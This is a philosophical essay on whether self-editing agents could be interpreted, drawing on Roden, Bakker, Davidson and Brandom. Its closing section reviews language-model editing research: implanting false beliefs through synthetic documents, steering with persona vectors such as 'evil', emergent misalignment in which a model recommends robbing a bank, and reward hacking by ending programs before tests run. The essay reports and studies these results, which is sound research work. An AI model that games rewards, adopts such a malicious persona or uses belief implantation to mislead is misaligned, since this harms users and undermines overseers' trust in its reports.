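A simple model shows how such a decline could speed up. Suppose Ana's concern for the future stands at 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. Each evening she faces a temptation whose strength is equally likely to fall anywhere on the same scale. If the temptation is stronger than her concern, she lowers her concern by 1, and she never raises it. At first the temptation is strong enough on only one evening in ten, so the first step takes ten evenings on average. Once her concern is down to 5, the temptation is strong enough on half of evenings. On average her concern would reach 0 after about four weeks,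 with the first step taking more than a third of that time.

The mapmaker that refused to give up maps would not take that first step, because it would judge the whole decline by its present goals. Schwitzgebel's point applies to people, who don't always look so far ahead. They could still protect themselves without giving up the technology. If every change to Ana's concern for the future took a week to take effect, she could not use it to get through a single reckless evening, and she could cancel it when she felt more sensible. The decline could also run the other way, if someone turned her guilt up so high that she felt too guilty to allow herself any relief. People can already dampen their feelings, as patients do when they keep still for the dentist's drill, but they soon reach a limit, so nobody has had to learn when to stop.

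Someone who had switched off her guilt and her concern for the future need not be hard to predict. A colleague who knew about it would expect her to do whatever she most enjoyed that day, and would often be right. It would be much harder to hold her accountable. If she missed a meeting, her manager could still ask why, and she could truthfully say that she preferred to sleep, but his reproach would not affect her. If he didn't know about the switch, he would be in a crash space, because a reproach would seem appropriate but achieve nothing.

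Schwitzgebel thinks moral and political ideas can fail in the same way. "One person, one vote" gives no clear guidance if one person can become a million people the day before an election and merge back into one the day after. Officials might know how each of the million would vote and still not know how many votes to count.

### How Bakker's argument differs from Roden's

If Davidson was wrong and scientists discovered strict laws linking every brain state to a belief or desire, Roden's argument would lose its main support. But the laws wouldn't help Ana's manager, who can't see her brain and has about three seconds to guess why she closed the door. Bakker's argument is about the methods people use because they lack such knowledge.

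Bakker goes further, and thinks that these methods work worse as we learn more about the brain. In the interview, he gives the example of students whom teachers used to call lazy. Now that teachers can often point to a condition that explains the poor work, they no longer feel entitled to that judgment. Bakker thinks we follow a rule of thumb that if an action has a known cause in the brain, the person didn't mean to do it, and that we will therefore excuse more and more conduct as neuroscience advances. This could happen even if nobody's mind were edited. It is also a claim about praise and blame, and a teacher who stops calling a student lazy may still predict the student's next essay as well as before.

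The two arguments also cover different cases. Roden's argument applies only to hyperplastic agents, though he meant it to hold for anyone who tried to interpret them. Bakker's also covers much more ordinary changes, such as a drug or device that millions of people use to adjust one emotion. But he shows at most that human beings, with the heuristics they inherited, would stop understanding one another. An interpreter that did not rely on those heuristics, or had time to learn new ones, might still understand them.

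Bakker says his wider theory of how people understand themselves is empirical, and that neuroscience will confirm or refute it. His argument about cues is also empirical, and we can compare it with what happens when human minds change.

### People whose minds have changed

Human minds do stay fairly stable, as Bakker assumes. Psychologists check this by giving the same people a personality questionnaire years apart and comparing their places relative to one another. Most adults roughly keep their places, so an unusually outgoing forty-year-old will probably still be more outgoing than most of their peers at fifty. Children move around more. Even rough stability allows a lot of change. For example, if the correlation between the two sets of scores were 0.7, where 1 means everyone kept exactly the same place, someone who scored above average the first time would have about a three in four chance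 of doing so again.

We can't infer from this kind of stability how much people could change and still understand one another. The questionnaires measure broad traits, whereas Ana's colleagues predict her train from particular beliefs and desires, which can change in an afternoon. Parents also understand small children, whose abilities and interests may be very different after a few months. They watch their children for hours every day and notice most changes soon after they happen. Bakker could reply that the background is more stable than it looks, because children develop in ways that parents know from other children and their own childhoods.

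His own example of a human crash space is a psychotic episode, in which other people suddenly find that their usual cues no longer connect with what is going on in the person's mind. Many families would recognize this, but belief and desire are often still useful. A man who is convinced that his neighbors have poisoned his food will refuse to eat it, and his sister can predict this once she knows what he believes, though she may be unable to explain why he came to believe it or to argue him out of it.

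Some treatments for Parkinson's disease come closer to an edit. The disease kills cells that produce dopamine, a chemical that the brain needs to control movement and that also affects motivation. Drugs called dopamine agonists mimic dopamine and relieve stiffness and slowness. In a minority of patients, they also cause compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behavior, which often fades when doctors reduce the dose or stop the drug.

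A retired teacher who has never cared for gambling might begin, some months after starting such a drug, to spend his evenings at a casino. He goes on Fridays because he believes his wife will be at choir practice, and he hides the bank statements because he does not want her to find out. Everything he does makes sense in terms of what he believes and wants. Once his wife knows he wants to gamble, she can predict him quite well, and she may guess where he has put the statements.

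Beliefs and desires stop helping when she asks why he wants to gamble at all. He may say that he enjoys it or that he is due for a win, but he had the same opportunities for forty years and ignored them. The best explanation of the new desire is that he started taking the drug. In Hieronymi's terms, he did not arrive at the desire by answering a question about what was worth doing. His doctor did not intend it either, so it is harder to explain by anyone's reasons than the false belief that Dennett's scientist tried to give Tom.

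Before his wife learns about the drug, she is in something like a crash space. She sees that he goes out at night, lies about it and spends money in secret, and she may conclude that he is having an affair, because those cues usually point to one. Her mistake supports Bakker. But she recovers from it by learning about the chemical cause, and afterward she can still use his beliefs and desires to predict where he will go, while also asking his doctor to change the prescription. The causal explanation replaces only part of the explanation in terms of beliefs and desires.

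Knowing the cause also changes how she holds him to account, much as Bakker would expect. She will probably blame him less for the money he has lost. She can still ask him to hand over his bank cards, and she can reasonably be angry if he promises to and then doesn't. A rule that excused everything with a known cause in the brain would excuse the broken promise too, and few people would apply it so strictly.

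His case is easy in one respect, because he is one altered person among many unaltered ones and his doctor can recognize the problem from other patients' reactions to the same drug. If everyone took a different drug every month, his wife would have no ordinary husband to compare him with and his doctor would have no earlier patients to learn from.

### Would people learn to read one another again?

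Bakker thinks adaptation has depended on everyone having much the same body and brain, and he does not see how we could think past the point at which that stops being true. He grants much of the obvious objection that people would adapt, as they have before. In the interview he said that humans have long reworked their inherited social tools to keep up with changes in how they live. He also allowed that psychologists have adapted folk psychology to particular experiments well enough to make useful predictions, although he doubts how far these extend beyond the laboratory.

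Whether people could adapt depends partly on how quickly cues change compared with how quickly people can learn them. Suppose Ana's manager needs two weeks to learn what a new expression means. If the expression keeps its meaning for a year, he can read it correctly for about 96 percent of that time. If it keeps its meaning for three weeks, he can read it for only the last third of that time, and if it changes every ten days, he never learns to read it. He could do much better if Ana told him about each change, as long as he could trust what she said. A community of self-editors would therefore have a strong reason to punish people who lied about their edits.

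The philosopher Allen Buchanan has given the best-known case against alarm about enhancement. In an interview with *The Atlantic*, reposted in *Cognitive Enhancement* (2012), he pointed out that people have already improved their mental capacities through literacy, numeracy and the institutions of science, and more recently through computers and the internet. In *The Subject of Enhancement*, Meacham describes the strategy as defining "enhancement" to cover everything that has extended our abilities, so that new biomedical enhancements do not differ in kind from technologies everyone accepts. Meacham thinks Buchanan uses it effectively against people who oppose enhancement as such.

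Buchanan also accused these opponents of a "rosy pre-Darwinian view" of nature. The New Atlantis quotes him as saying that they treat a human being as a harmonious, delicately balanced whole, like the work of a master engineer. The same article criticizes his appeal to evolution but describes him as much warier of the ethical and social problems than many other supporters of enhancement. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that in *Beyond Humanity?* he wanted to move the debate from whether we should transform human nature to how we should use the new technologies responsibly.

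Bakker has said that Buchanan's arguments are well thought out and seem to count directly against crash space. But the complaint about master engineers doesn't count against it, because Bakker also takes the Darwinian view and describes humans as an accidental bundle of fixes for problems their ancestors happened to face. Such a bundle may be more vulnerable to tinkering than a well-engineered machine, since an engineer might have built in protection against changes that evolution never had to deal with.

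The examples of literacy and computers are a more serious difficulty for Bakker. He answers by distinguishing between changing our surroundings and changing ourselves. He says that crash spaces build up gradually and locally when people change their surroundings, as when an old fear no longer matches any real danger, but that people who change their own brains change how they relate to every situation at once. Reading and writing let Ana's manager learn what she thinks from a letter, without making him any worse than his ancestors at seeing that someone is upset. A device that let Ana switch off her distress would affect what he could tell about her in meetings, on the phone and at lunch.

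Bakker's distinction has some merit, but it is not as sharp as Bakker makes it. Learning to read changes the brain too, and readers take that change with them everywhere. Some changes to the body, such as surgery to correct eyesight, hardly affect how other people understand the person. How much an enhancement disturbs social life seems to depend on which cues it alters, how many people have it and whether others can tell. Its location inside the head does not determine any of these.

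In *Introduction to Part One*, Schwitzgebel describes a conservative about enhancement, who wants technology to remain a tool outside our bodies and minds. Bakker's argument doesn't much reassure this conservative either, because Bakker expects outside technology to do similar damage. In the interview he imagined a world with a hundred thousand chatbots for every human being, all setting off social responses that evolved when there were only people to respond to.

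Buchanan's later work suggests another way to adapt, by relying less on inherited heuristics. According to a PhilPeople summary, he argued in *Our Moral Fate* (2020) that evolution would have favored a morality that responds flexibly to its environment, and that designing better institutions is therefore a better way to shape morality than biomedical intervention. Buchanan and Powell add in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that scientists have only recently begun to study people's biases and how to correct them, but warn that moral progress is not inevitable.

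Institutions already let people deal with others they can't read at all. A bank will lend to a woman its staff have never seen, because it has her payment record and a court will enforce the contract. Self-editors could have similar arrangements, such as a public register of edits or a waiting period before an edit takes effect. A bank can rely on these without knowing how its customer feels, but her friends would find a register a poor substitute for being able to read her, since they want to know whether she is upset today and the register may not show that.

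## Could there be an agent that no one can interpret?

In 2015 Roden concluded that hyperplastic agents would be "radically uninterpretable". By this he meant that nobody could usefully make even basic assumptions about them, such as a bank's assumption that a stranger it lends to wants the money and understands what she has signed. Some philosophers would reply that this conclusion refutes itself, because they think that something nobody could interpret would have no thoughts, and that something without thoughts would not be an agent.

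### Why a thinker might need an interpreter

The best-known case for this reply comes from Davidson, whose view of the mind Roden had borrowed. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) asked whether there could be a language that we could not translate into our own at all. He first considered a quick answer, that any evidence that we couldn't interpret some activity would also be evidence that it wasn't speech. If aliens made noises in which we could never find a statement or a question, we would have little reason to call the noises a language. Davidson thought this answer was true but needed an argument, because without one it would only be a stipulation that nothing counts as a language unless we can translate it.

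Davidson looked for an argument against untranslatable languages in the connection between speech and belief. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honor bright must intend to present herself as believing it. We could hardly ascribe such a specific belief and intention to her unless we could translate her words. But Davidson admitted that his argument would remain obscure until he could say more about this connection.

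His essay *Thought and Talk* contains a fuller argument. Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, a paper from 2017, presents it roughly like this:

1. To believe something is to hold it true.
2. Nobody can hold something true without understanding that a belief can be mistaken.
3. Anyone who understands this must be able to ascribe true and false beliefs to others.
4. Ascribing beliefs to others requires a language in common with them.
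5. So a creature without language has no beliefs.

If this is right, a hyperplastic agent could have beliefs only if it could share a language with someone. An agent that nobody could interpret would have no beliefs, however clever its behavior looked.

Davidson's example was a dog that we say knows its master is home. The master is Mr. Smith, who is also the president of a bank. Davidson thought we have no real idea how to settle whether the dog knows that the president of the bank is home, whereas we could ask a person.

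This example doesn't show that the dog has no beliefs. Its beliefs may be less definite than ours, or definite but impossible for us to find out. The second step of the argument is also doubtful. If a dog hears a car, runs to the door wagging its tail and finds a stranger, it stops wagging. It seems to have corrected a mistake without having any thoughts about mistakes. Roden pointed out in 2018 that if agents have to take part in language or shared practices, hardly any nonhuman animals are agents.

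Davidson had another reason to believe that a thinker needs to interact with others. Many things cause a creature's responses, and he thought that only interaction with a second creature could determine which of them its thoughts are about. When Ana says "train", the cause might be the train or the pattern of light reaching her eyes. If a colleague responds to the same train, it becomes clearer that both are talking about the train. Montminy argues in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* that Davidson shows at best that a thinker must be capable of such interaction, which doesn't require it to have ever met anyone. On this weaker view, a hyperplastic agent that had always lived alone could have thoughts, as long as somebody could interpret it if they met.

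### Interpreters on other planets

Perhaps hyperplastic agents could interpret one another even if we could not interpret any of them. Davidson discussed a similar possibility, in which we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Small losses in translation could add up to produce this situation. Suppose each step in a chain of languages loses 5 percent of what the previous language could express. After twenty steps, about 36 percent of the original would be left, and after sixty, less than 5 percent.

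Davidson thought that this example changed nothing, because we would have to know that the Saturnian really was translating. If the Saturnian told us so, we might wonder whether we had understood him. That doubt is reasonable if we have only his word. But if, whenever a Plutonian made a certain series of noises, the Saturnian walked to a place he had never visited and came back with water, we would have good evidence that he had learned something from the Plutonian that we could not. Davidson's reply shows that it might be hard to confirm that a creature has thoughts only others can interpret, but not that no such creature could exist.

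A single hyperplastic agent could form a chain of this kind over time. Each version might understand the next, even though the first could not understand the sixtieth.

### Keeping score

The philosopher Robert Brandom defends a different version of the view that agents need one another. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he agrees with Dennett that we ascribe beliefs to make sense of behavior in light of reasons. But as Roden explains, Brandom thinks Dennett says too little about the interpreter. Interpreting something is a way of having thoughts about it. If a frog's belief that there is a fly nearby depends on our interpreting the frog, and our own beliefs depend in the same way on someone interpreting us, we never reach an interpreter whose thoughts don't depend on another interpretation.

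Brandom therefore distinguished two kinds of intentionality, or aboutness. Frogs and maze-running robots have only ascribed intentionality, which depends on how others interpret them. Interpreters must have original intentionality, which Brandom thought belongs only to creatures that hold one another to norms. He called these creatures sapient, and used "sentient" for those that merely respond differently to different things around them.

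The norms he had in mind govern what people say and what follows from it. If Ana says that the car outside is red, she is committed to its being colored, and her colleagues can object if she denies this. They can also ask what entitles her to say that the car is red. In Roden's example, someone who sees a masked man in a red costume climbing a skyscraper is entitled to say that Spiderman is climbing it, but not that Peter Parker is, unless she has learned that they are the same man. On this account, understanding a speaker means keeping track of these commitments and entitlements as they change, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

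Brandom's account may leave more room for hyperplastic agents than Roden allows. Brandom treats beliefs and intentions as statuses that people attribute to one another, rather than as items in the head. Suppose Ana promises to be on the 6:40, then deletes her intention to catch it that night. Her colleagues will still hold her to the promise, and her edit no more cancels her commitment than forgetting a debt would cancel the debt. An agent that edited itself every night could therefore remain a full member of Brandom's community if it kept a record of its commitments and responded when others challenged it.

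The agent could also edit away its willingness to respond. The others might keep score for a while, but the agent would no longer be taking part. If it still moved about and protected itself, Brandom would presumably classify it with the frog.

### Can we know in advance what every agent must be like?

Davidson and Brandom both imply that we already know something about every possible agent. Roden calls this idea, when applied to our technological successors, anthropologically bounded posthumanism. He uses "posthuman" for any descendant of humans or their technology that has come to act outside the human system that produced it. On the bounded view, all agents must meet certain conditions, and any agent that knows it is an agent can work out what those conditions are. Humans know that they are agents, so they can work out what posthuman agents would have to be like. If the conditions include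 answering to shared norms, even a robot with a very strange body would have to belong to some community and probably speak a language.

Roden defends the opposite view, anthropologically unbounded posthumanism, on which we can't know such things by reflecting on ourselves. Posthumans might be sociable and talkative, or they might differ from us in ways we can't imagine until we make some or become posthuman ourselves.

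Being independent of humans would not by itself make posthumans hard to understand. Roden granted this in a passage that *dark posthumanism the weird template* (2016) reprints, and credited the philosopher Ray Brassier with a similar point about the world in general. Mountains exist whether or not anyone thinks about them, and geologists understand them quite well. Roden therefore needed further reasons to think posthumans might be uninterpretable, and the hyperplastic agent gave him one. He also needed to answer those who say that nothing uninterpretable could be an agent.

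### Interpretable by whom?

Roden answers that nobody has explained what an interpreter is. Brandom holds that norms exist because people treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect. Roden asks what makes it true that these people are applying one norm and not another.

An agent's past behavior can't determine which rule it is following. Saul Kripke imagined someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule he called "quus", which gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. For 60 and 70, addition gives 130 and quus gives 5. Considering how she is disposed to answer sums she hasn't tried doesn't help, because she may be disposed to make mistakes, and we can't tell from her dispositions alone which answers would be mistakes.

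Brandom agrees with all this, and he tries to build norms out of simple reactions to other people's behavior. In one of his examples, a ticket-taker entitles people to go through a door by accepting their tickets. But a ticket-taker who lets ticket holders in might be following a rule that admits only people born within five miles. He might even be following a rule that admits nobody, and breaking it every time. Brandom could rule these out by supposing that the ticket-taker judges that anyone with a ticket may enter. But as the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi objected, a judgment already has content, and Brandom was trying to explain how creatures without thoughts with content could have come to have them.

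Brandom might instead say that people follow a norm if a competent interpreter would describe them as following it. According to Roden, this does not explain what makes the interpreter competent. Calling an agent "interpretable in principle" has no clear meaning until we say what sort of being would do the interpreting.

On Davidson's view, thoughts are a little like money, in that a thought must be something someone could interpret, just as money must be something someone could accept as payment. A coin that every shop in one city refuses may still be accepted abroad, so to know that nobody could accept it, we would have to know who else there might be. Roden's objection is strong against anyone who claims to know what interpreters there could be.

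The objection doesn't show that uninterpretable agents are possible, however. Roden himself says that explaining thought by interpretation is unilluminating rather than false. Ana's colleagues interpret her every day without being able to say what rules out quus, so a practice that nobody can explain may still work on many kinds of minds. The objection also applies to Roden's own conclusion. If "someone could interpret it" has no clear meaning until we say who, neither does "no one could interpret it". In 2017 he claimed less than he had two years earlier, writing that hyperplastic agents would be uninterpretable for "discursive creatures", those that give and ask for reasons in language, but that this did not make them uninterpretable altogether.

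### Three claims that cannot all be true

In 2018 Roden presented the problem as an argument between two sea monsters, Scylla and Charybdis. It involves three claims, at least one of which must be false:

1. There could be hyperplastic agents.
2. Nobody could recognize a hyperplastic agent as an agent.
3. If something is an agent, somebody could recognize it as one.

Charybdis gives up the first claim. She thinks it absurd that a concept could apply to things we could never apply it to, so hyperplastic beings would not count as agents. She must then accept that something might escape from its makers, defend itself and rebuild itself according to a plan without being an agent. She also has to say who "somebody" is in the third claim. Roden argues that if she can't, she can claim only that agents are whatever we call agents under our present practices. We can learn little from that about a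 future in which those practices may have disappeared.

Scylla gives up the third claim and accepts that there could be agents nobody can recognize. This avoids the difficulty about interpreters, but she has to explain what makes such a thing an agent, since neither its behavior nor anyone's understanding of it can show that it is one.

Neither of them questions the second claim, although it has the least support. Recognizing an agent is often much easier than interpreting one. If Ana hears two strangers quarreling in a language she doesn't know, she can tell they are agents long before she knows what the quarrel is about. A hyperplastic agent that rebuilt itself every night might still move away from floods and return to its power supply. Someone who watched it for a few weeks could reasonably conclude it was an agent, even if she never learned anything else about what it wanted.

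Roden also has to use the language of beliefs and desires to introduce his example. He describes an agent that dislikes certain memories and wishes to stay alive. Readers understand why it cuts the link between milk and those memories because they know what it is like to want to be rid of something. Roden could reply that he describes the agent this way only for our benefit, and that it would use an "entirely different idiom" to describe itself.

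But it might be hard to tell whether the idiom was different. Davidson imagined becoming Minister of Scientific Language and telling people to stop using words for thoughts and intentions and to talk about physiological states instead. He would not know whether they had followed his advice, because the new phrases might play the same role as the old ones. A hyperplastic agent might have a term for a state that it enters after reading a timetable and that helps get it to the platform in time for the 6:40. An interpreter might translate the term as "believing that the train leaves at 6:40". Roden would say that this translation is inexact, because the agent can tell from its structure alone whether it is in the state, and nobody can tell from structure alone whether an agent has a belief. Even an inexact translation might be good enough to predict which train the agent would catch.

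### Agency without beliefs

If agents don't have to be interpretable, Roden needs another way to distinguish them from everything else. A wrecked ship or a discarded phone no longer serves human purposes, but it isn't a posthuman agent. He proposes that an agent is a functionally autonomous system, meaning one that keeps itself going while becoming useful to other things. We could look for this autonomy by checking whether a system finds energy and repairs damage, without deciding what it believes.

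The definition covers dogs and bacteria, which is an advantage over Davidson's and Brandom's accounts. It may cover too much, since a candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting wax and drawing in air, and is useful to people. The definition also leaves out responsibility. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complained that Roden could have said more in his book about the difference between agency and moral agency, because posthumans might be agents without being moral agents.

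Roden later argued in *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom* that musical improvisation involves a kind of autonomy that rules neither govern nor constitute. If he is right, we have reason to doubt that every free action consists in following a norm. His argument gives less support to the idea of an uninterpretable agent, because other musicians can usually follow what an improviser is doing well enough to join in.

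Hyperplastic agents are a problem even for functional autonomy. Most living things maintain something fairly definite, such as a boundary or a body temperature. In 2018 Roden admitted that a hyperplastic agent, which has no such fixed feature, would not maintain itself in any sense known from biology. He had also changed his definition so that it no longer required the agent to keep its agency when it edited itself.

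He responded by loosening the concept of agency further. His first version of unbounded posthumanism had assumed that all agents maintain themselves. In the second, the concept of an agent is "maximally indeterminate", and we have no principled way to tell when a posthuman agent has appeared. Because this version has no test for agency, it avoids the objection that hyperplastic beings would fail one. But it also leaves the claim that there could be hyperplastic agents with very little content.

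He may have conceded too much. To remain hyperplastic, an agent needs energy, some way of detecting its own structure and some way of changing it. It could meet these needs in many ways, but the needs would stay the same, just as a company that replaces its staff, offices and products still has to pay its bills. So the agent has something to maintain after all, and an observer has something to predict.

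Roden's use of Davidson also creates a conflict. Davidson held that what someone believes depends on the most reasonable interpretation of what they say and do. If so, it is hard for Roden to say that a hyperplastic agent has beliefs that no possible interpretation could reveal. But he needs it to have beliefs, because otherwise its edits would have no beliefs to remove. The 2018 version doesn't rely on Davidson, so it avoids this conflict, but Roden then needs another reason to think that nobody can infer mental states from physical ones.

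### No human, no one, or not even itself

The claim that no human could interpret a hyperplastic agent is the easiest to defend, though only for agents that edit themselves too fast for people to follow. Neither Roden's argument nor Davidson's shows that there could be an agent with beliefs that no one could interpret. Interpreters who were faster than humans, or who had a copy of the agent to study, might succeed. If Davidson is right, an agent that no possible interpreter could understand would have no beliefs.

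Roden's argument is mainly about whether the agent could interpret itself, and knowing its current beliefs is different from predicting its later ones. Ana doesn't need to study her brain to find out whether she believes that the 6:40 is running. She considers whether it is running and learns from her answer what she believes. A hyperplastic agent could do the same without knowing any law about its circuits. It would learn only what it believed at that moment, so it could still be wrong about what it would believe after its next edit.

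Even this would fail if the agent's beliefs changed faster than it could finish a thought. By the time it worked out that the train was running, it would have lost the beliefs about the timetable it had reasoned from, and perhaps its interest in trains. It would be hard to say that such an agent believed anything about the 6:40. An interpreter who could read every state of its brain might find nothing that lasted long enough to count as a belief.

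## Can the psychological effects of editing a language model be foreseen?

Nobody has built a hyperplastic agent, but engineers can already change any number inside a language model. People describe these models much as they describe one another, saying, for example, that a model thinks a bridge is safe or tends to flatter its users. Researchers have edited many models and recorded how their answers and actions changed. These results provide some evidence about Roden's claim that nobody can reliably infer the mental effects of an edit.

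A language model consists mainly of weights, often billions of numbers that determine how it continues a piece of text. An engineer can read every weight exactly and still have no idea what the model will say about cakes. She can edit it in two main ways. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the finished model on new examples. Activation steering changes the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a particular text, but not its weights. Either way, she could list every number she had changed, but she needs to foresee how the model will behave afterward, both where she meant to change its behavior and everywhere else.

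### Cakes at 450 degrees

Before 2025, researchers mostly edited one fact at a time, by finding the part of a network that stored it and overwriting that part. Meng and others mainly checked whether the model recalled the new fact. Cohen and others found that edited models often failed to draw simple conclusions from such facts.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compares overwriting with a newer method called synthetic document fine-tuning. Suppose the researchers want a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They start with a description of a few paragraphs about a world where this is true. A language model then writes tens of thousands of documents from that world, such as textbook pages and news articles. The researchers fine-tune the target model on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages help keep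 the model from bringing up oven temperatures when it answers unrelated questions.

Researchers implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. To test whether the model would rely on a claim that nobody had mentioned, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The model's answers usually fitted the false claim. A model implanted with the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law even applied it when estimating how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

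The edited model also kept agreeing with most of the claims when challenged. When the researchers told it that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense, its agreement fell only slightly. When a second model argued against a claim for four turns, the edited model often tried to persuade the second model instead. In a test on a different model, more time to reason made no consistent difference.

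Prompting and direct overwriting did worse. For prompting, the researchers had another language model write 20 prompts designed to convince the model of each claim, and used the best one. The model then relied on the claim in its work but often gave it up under questioning. Direct overwriting tended to change one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent belief. Dennett's story about Tom would lead us to expect this, because nothing else in Tom's mind fitted the belief that he had a brother in Cleveland. The synthetic documents supply the related information that Tom's belief lacked.

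Edits worked better when the claim was more plausible. It was easy to convince the model that a golfer had turned down a move to a rival tour in 2022, but much harder to convince it of the inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the mistakes in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as one of them. An engineer can therefore use the intentional stance to partly predict whether an edit that changes billions of numbers will succeed, by considering what the model already believes.

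### One model for any false fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to replace these runs with a single one. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of invented facts, each preceded by a prompt that stated the document's fact in a marked place. They hoped the model would learn to treat any statement in that place as something it already knew. If this worked, anyone could change one of the model's beliefs by typing a sentence there.

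To test this, they used facts the model had never trained on. They counted a success only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions about the facts, the original model succeeded 9 percent of the time. After training on 100 facts, the rate was 65 percent, and after 10,000 it was 86 percent, so each tenfold increase added roughly ten points. The success rate on new facts thus rose along a fairly smooth curve, whereas Roden thought a hyperplastic agent couldn't use its last hundred edits to predict the next one. But the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rate was lower on two public collections of false facts.

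These beliefs were also weaker under pressure than those produced by separate training. The model added things that nobody had put in the prompt. It dismissed the true account as outdated and invented authorities to support a false fact, much as Dennett's patient invented a taxi driver called Alfonso. An engineer could foresee that the model would add supporting details but not what they would be.

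Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly models classed various things as real or fictional, including Hogwarts and a made-up mineral called orrenite. Models each trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. This side effect would be easy to miss, because the models did about as well as before on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The model trained on thousands of facts kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones.

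Some side effects of training are weaker on questions less related to the training subject. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' answers shifted less on broad questions about the world than on direct political questions, but the training still affected their results on a test for gender bias.

### Steering a model's character

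Engineers can also change traits such as sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains a method, due to Chen and others, that starts from nothing more than a description of the trait in words. The researchers collect some answers in which the model shows the trait and some in which it does not, and record the model's activations for both. The difference between the two averages is a persona vector, v:

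v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

To steer the model, they add a multiple of this vector to its activation, h, while it runs:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should strengthen the trait, and a negative α should weaken it.

People using this method note which activity has accompanied a trait in the past and expect it to do so again, as Roden's agent might observe which cells became active when it remembered the milk. They do not work out a model's character from its structure. The method also requires that somebody has already described the model's behavior in psychological terms.

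Roden would reply that such a regularity may not last once the system changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested something close to this. The researchers derived vectors for the trait "evil" from copies of the model Apertus-8B saved at different points in its original training. They then added each vector to the finished assistant and had a judge score its answers. The earliest copy had trained on about 2 percent as much text as the latest, yet its vector raised the score for evil by 11 points. Vectors from later copies raised it by between 15 and 44 points. A direction from early in training therefore still had the expected effect at the end, even though the model's weights had changed. However, the network's overall design had stayed the same, and Roden grants that rough regularities may be reliable under that condition.

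Some side effects of steering are predictable too. *PERSONA* (2026) found that a vector that made a model more nervous also made it more careless, consistent with the correlation between the two traits. The effect on carelessness was 18 percent as large as the effect on nervousness.

But a vector that works in one setting may fail in another. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that some traits hardly respond to steering, and that combining more vectors makes the text less coherent. *VSPO* (2026) notes that the effects can depend heavily on how researchers construct the vector, where in the network they add it and what α they choose. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), researchers steered models along the five broad dimensions psychologists use to describe personality. Explicitly describing a personality in the prompt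 consistently overrode the vectors. So an engineer who knew which vector she had added, but not what the user had typed, could easily be wrong about how the model would behave.

### Bad advice about cars

In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers to 6,000 programming requests. The answers contained security flaws that users had not asked for. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow fault makes the model behave badly in general.

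*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and found the same effect after training on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The size of the effect varies with the field. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models on questions outside the field of their training and collected 1,344 answers from each. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8 percent after medical training, 27.3 percent after sports and 34.5 percent after finance.

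This looks like a good example for Roden. The engineers knew exactly what they had trained the model on, but a description such as "gives bad advice about cars" gave them little reason to expect a bank robbery. Wang and colleagues thought that such descriptions fail to capture how training changes the model's internal representations, so they examined those representations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features, in this case 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after this training, then strengthened or weakened them one at a time to see which affected the model's behavior.

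The most influential feature was most active on text in which morally questionable characters were speaking, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several others were related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, including nasty ones. Training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Those characters would also recommend robbing a bank, so the model starts to recommend that too.

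This explanation passed several tests, which matters because explanations like it are easy to invent after the event, as Dennett showed with his lectern. Strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better. Its activity separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error in the fields studied. When good and bad training data were mixed, the feature became noticeably more active with only 5 percent bad data, although the model still showed no misalignment on the test questions. Misalignment appeared when about 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad.

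The damage was also fairly easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code brought the rate of misaligned answers down to 0.1 percent, and a similar amount of good health advice brought it down to 0.5 percent. The health advice removed most of the general misalignment but less of the tendency to write insecure code, which remained more common than in the model trained on secure code.

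Researchers have also looked for warning signs during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked four models along seven directions related to alignment. A single combination of these directions accounted for 78.6 percent of the variation in how the models drifted. Harmless training could also cause a lot of drift, so the amount of drift alone was not enough to identify dangerous training, but the pattern across all seven directions helped.

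### A belief that backfired

Emergent misalignment can also result from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets a reward for success. Sometimes the model learns to collect the reward without doing the task, for instance by ending a program before any tests have run. A model that learns this behavior, known as reward hacking, may start to behave badly elsewhere. Researchers have found that stating in the training prompt that the hacks are acceptable often keeps the model from becoming malicious, though it still learns to hack.

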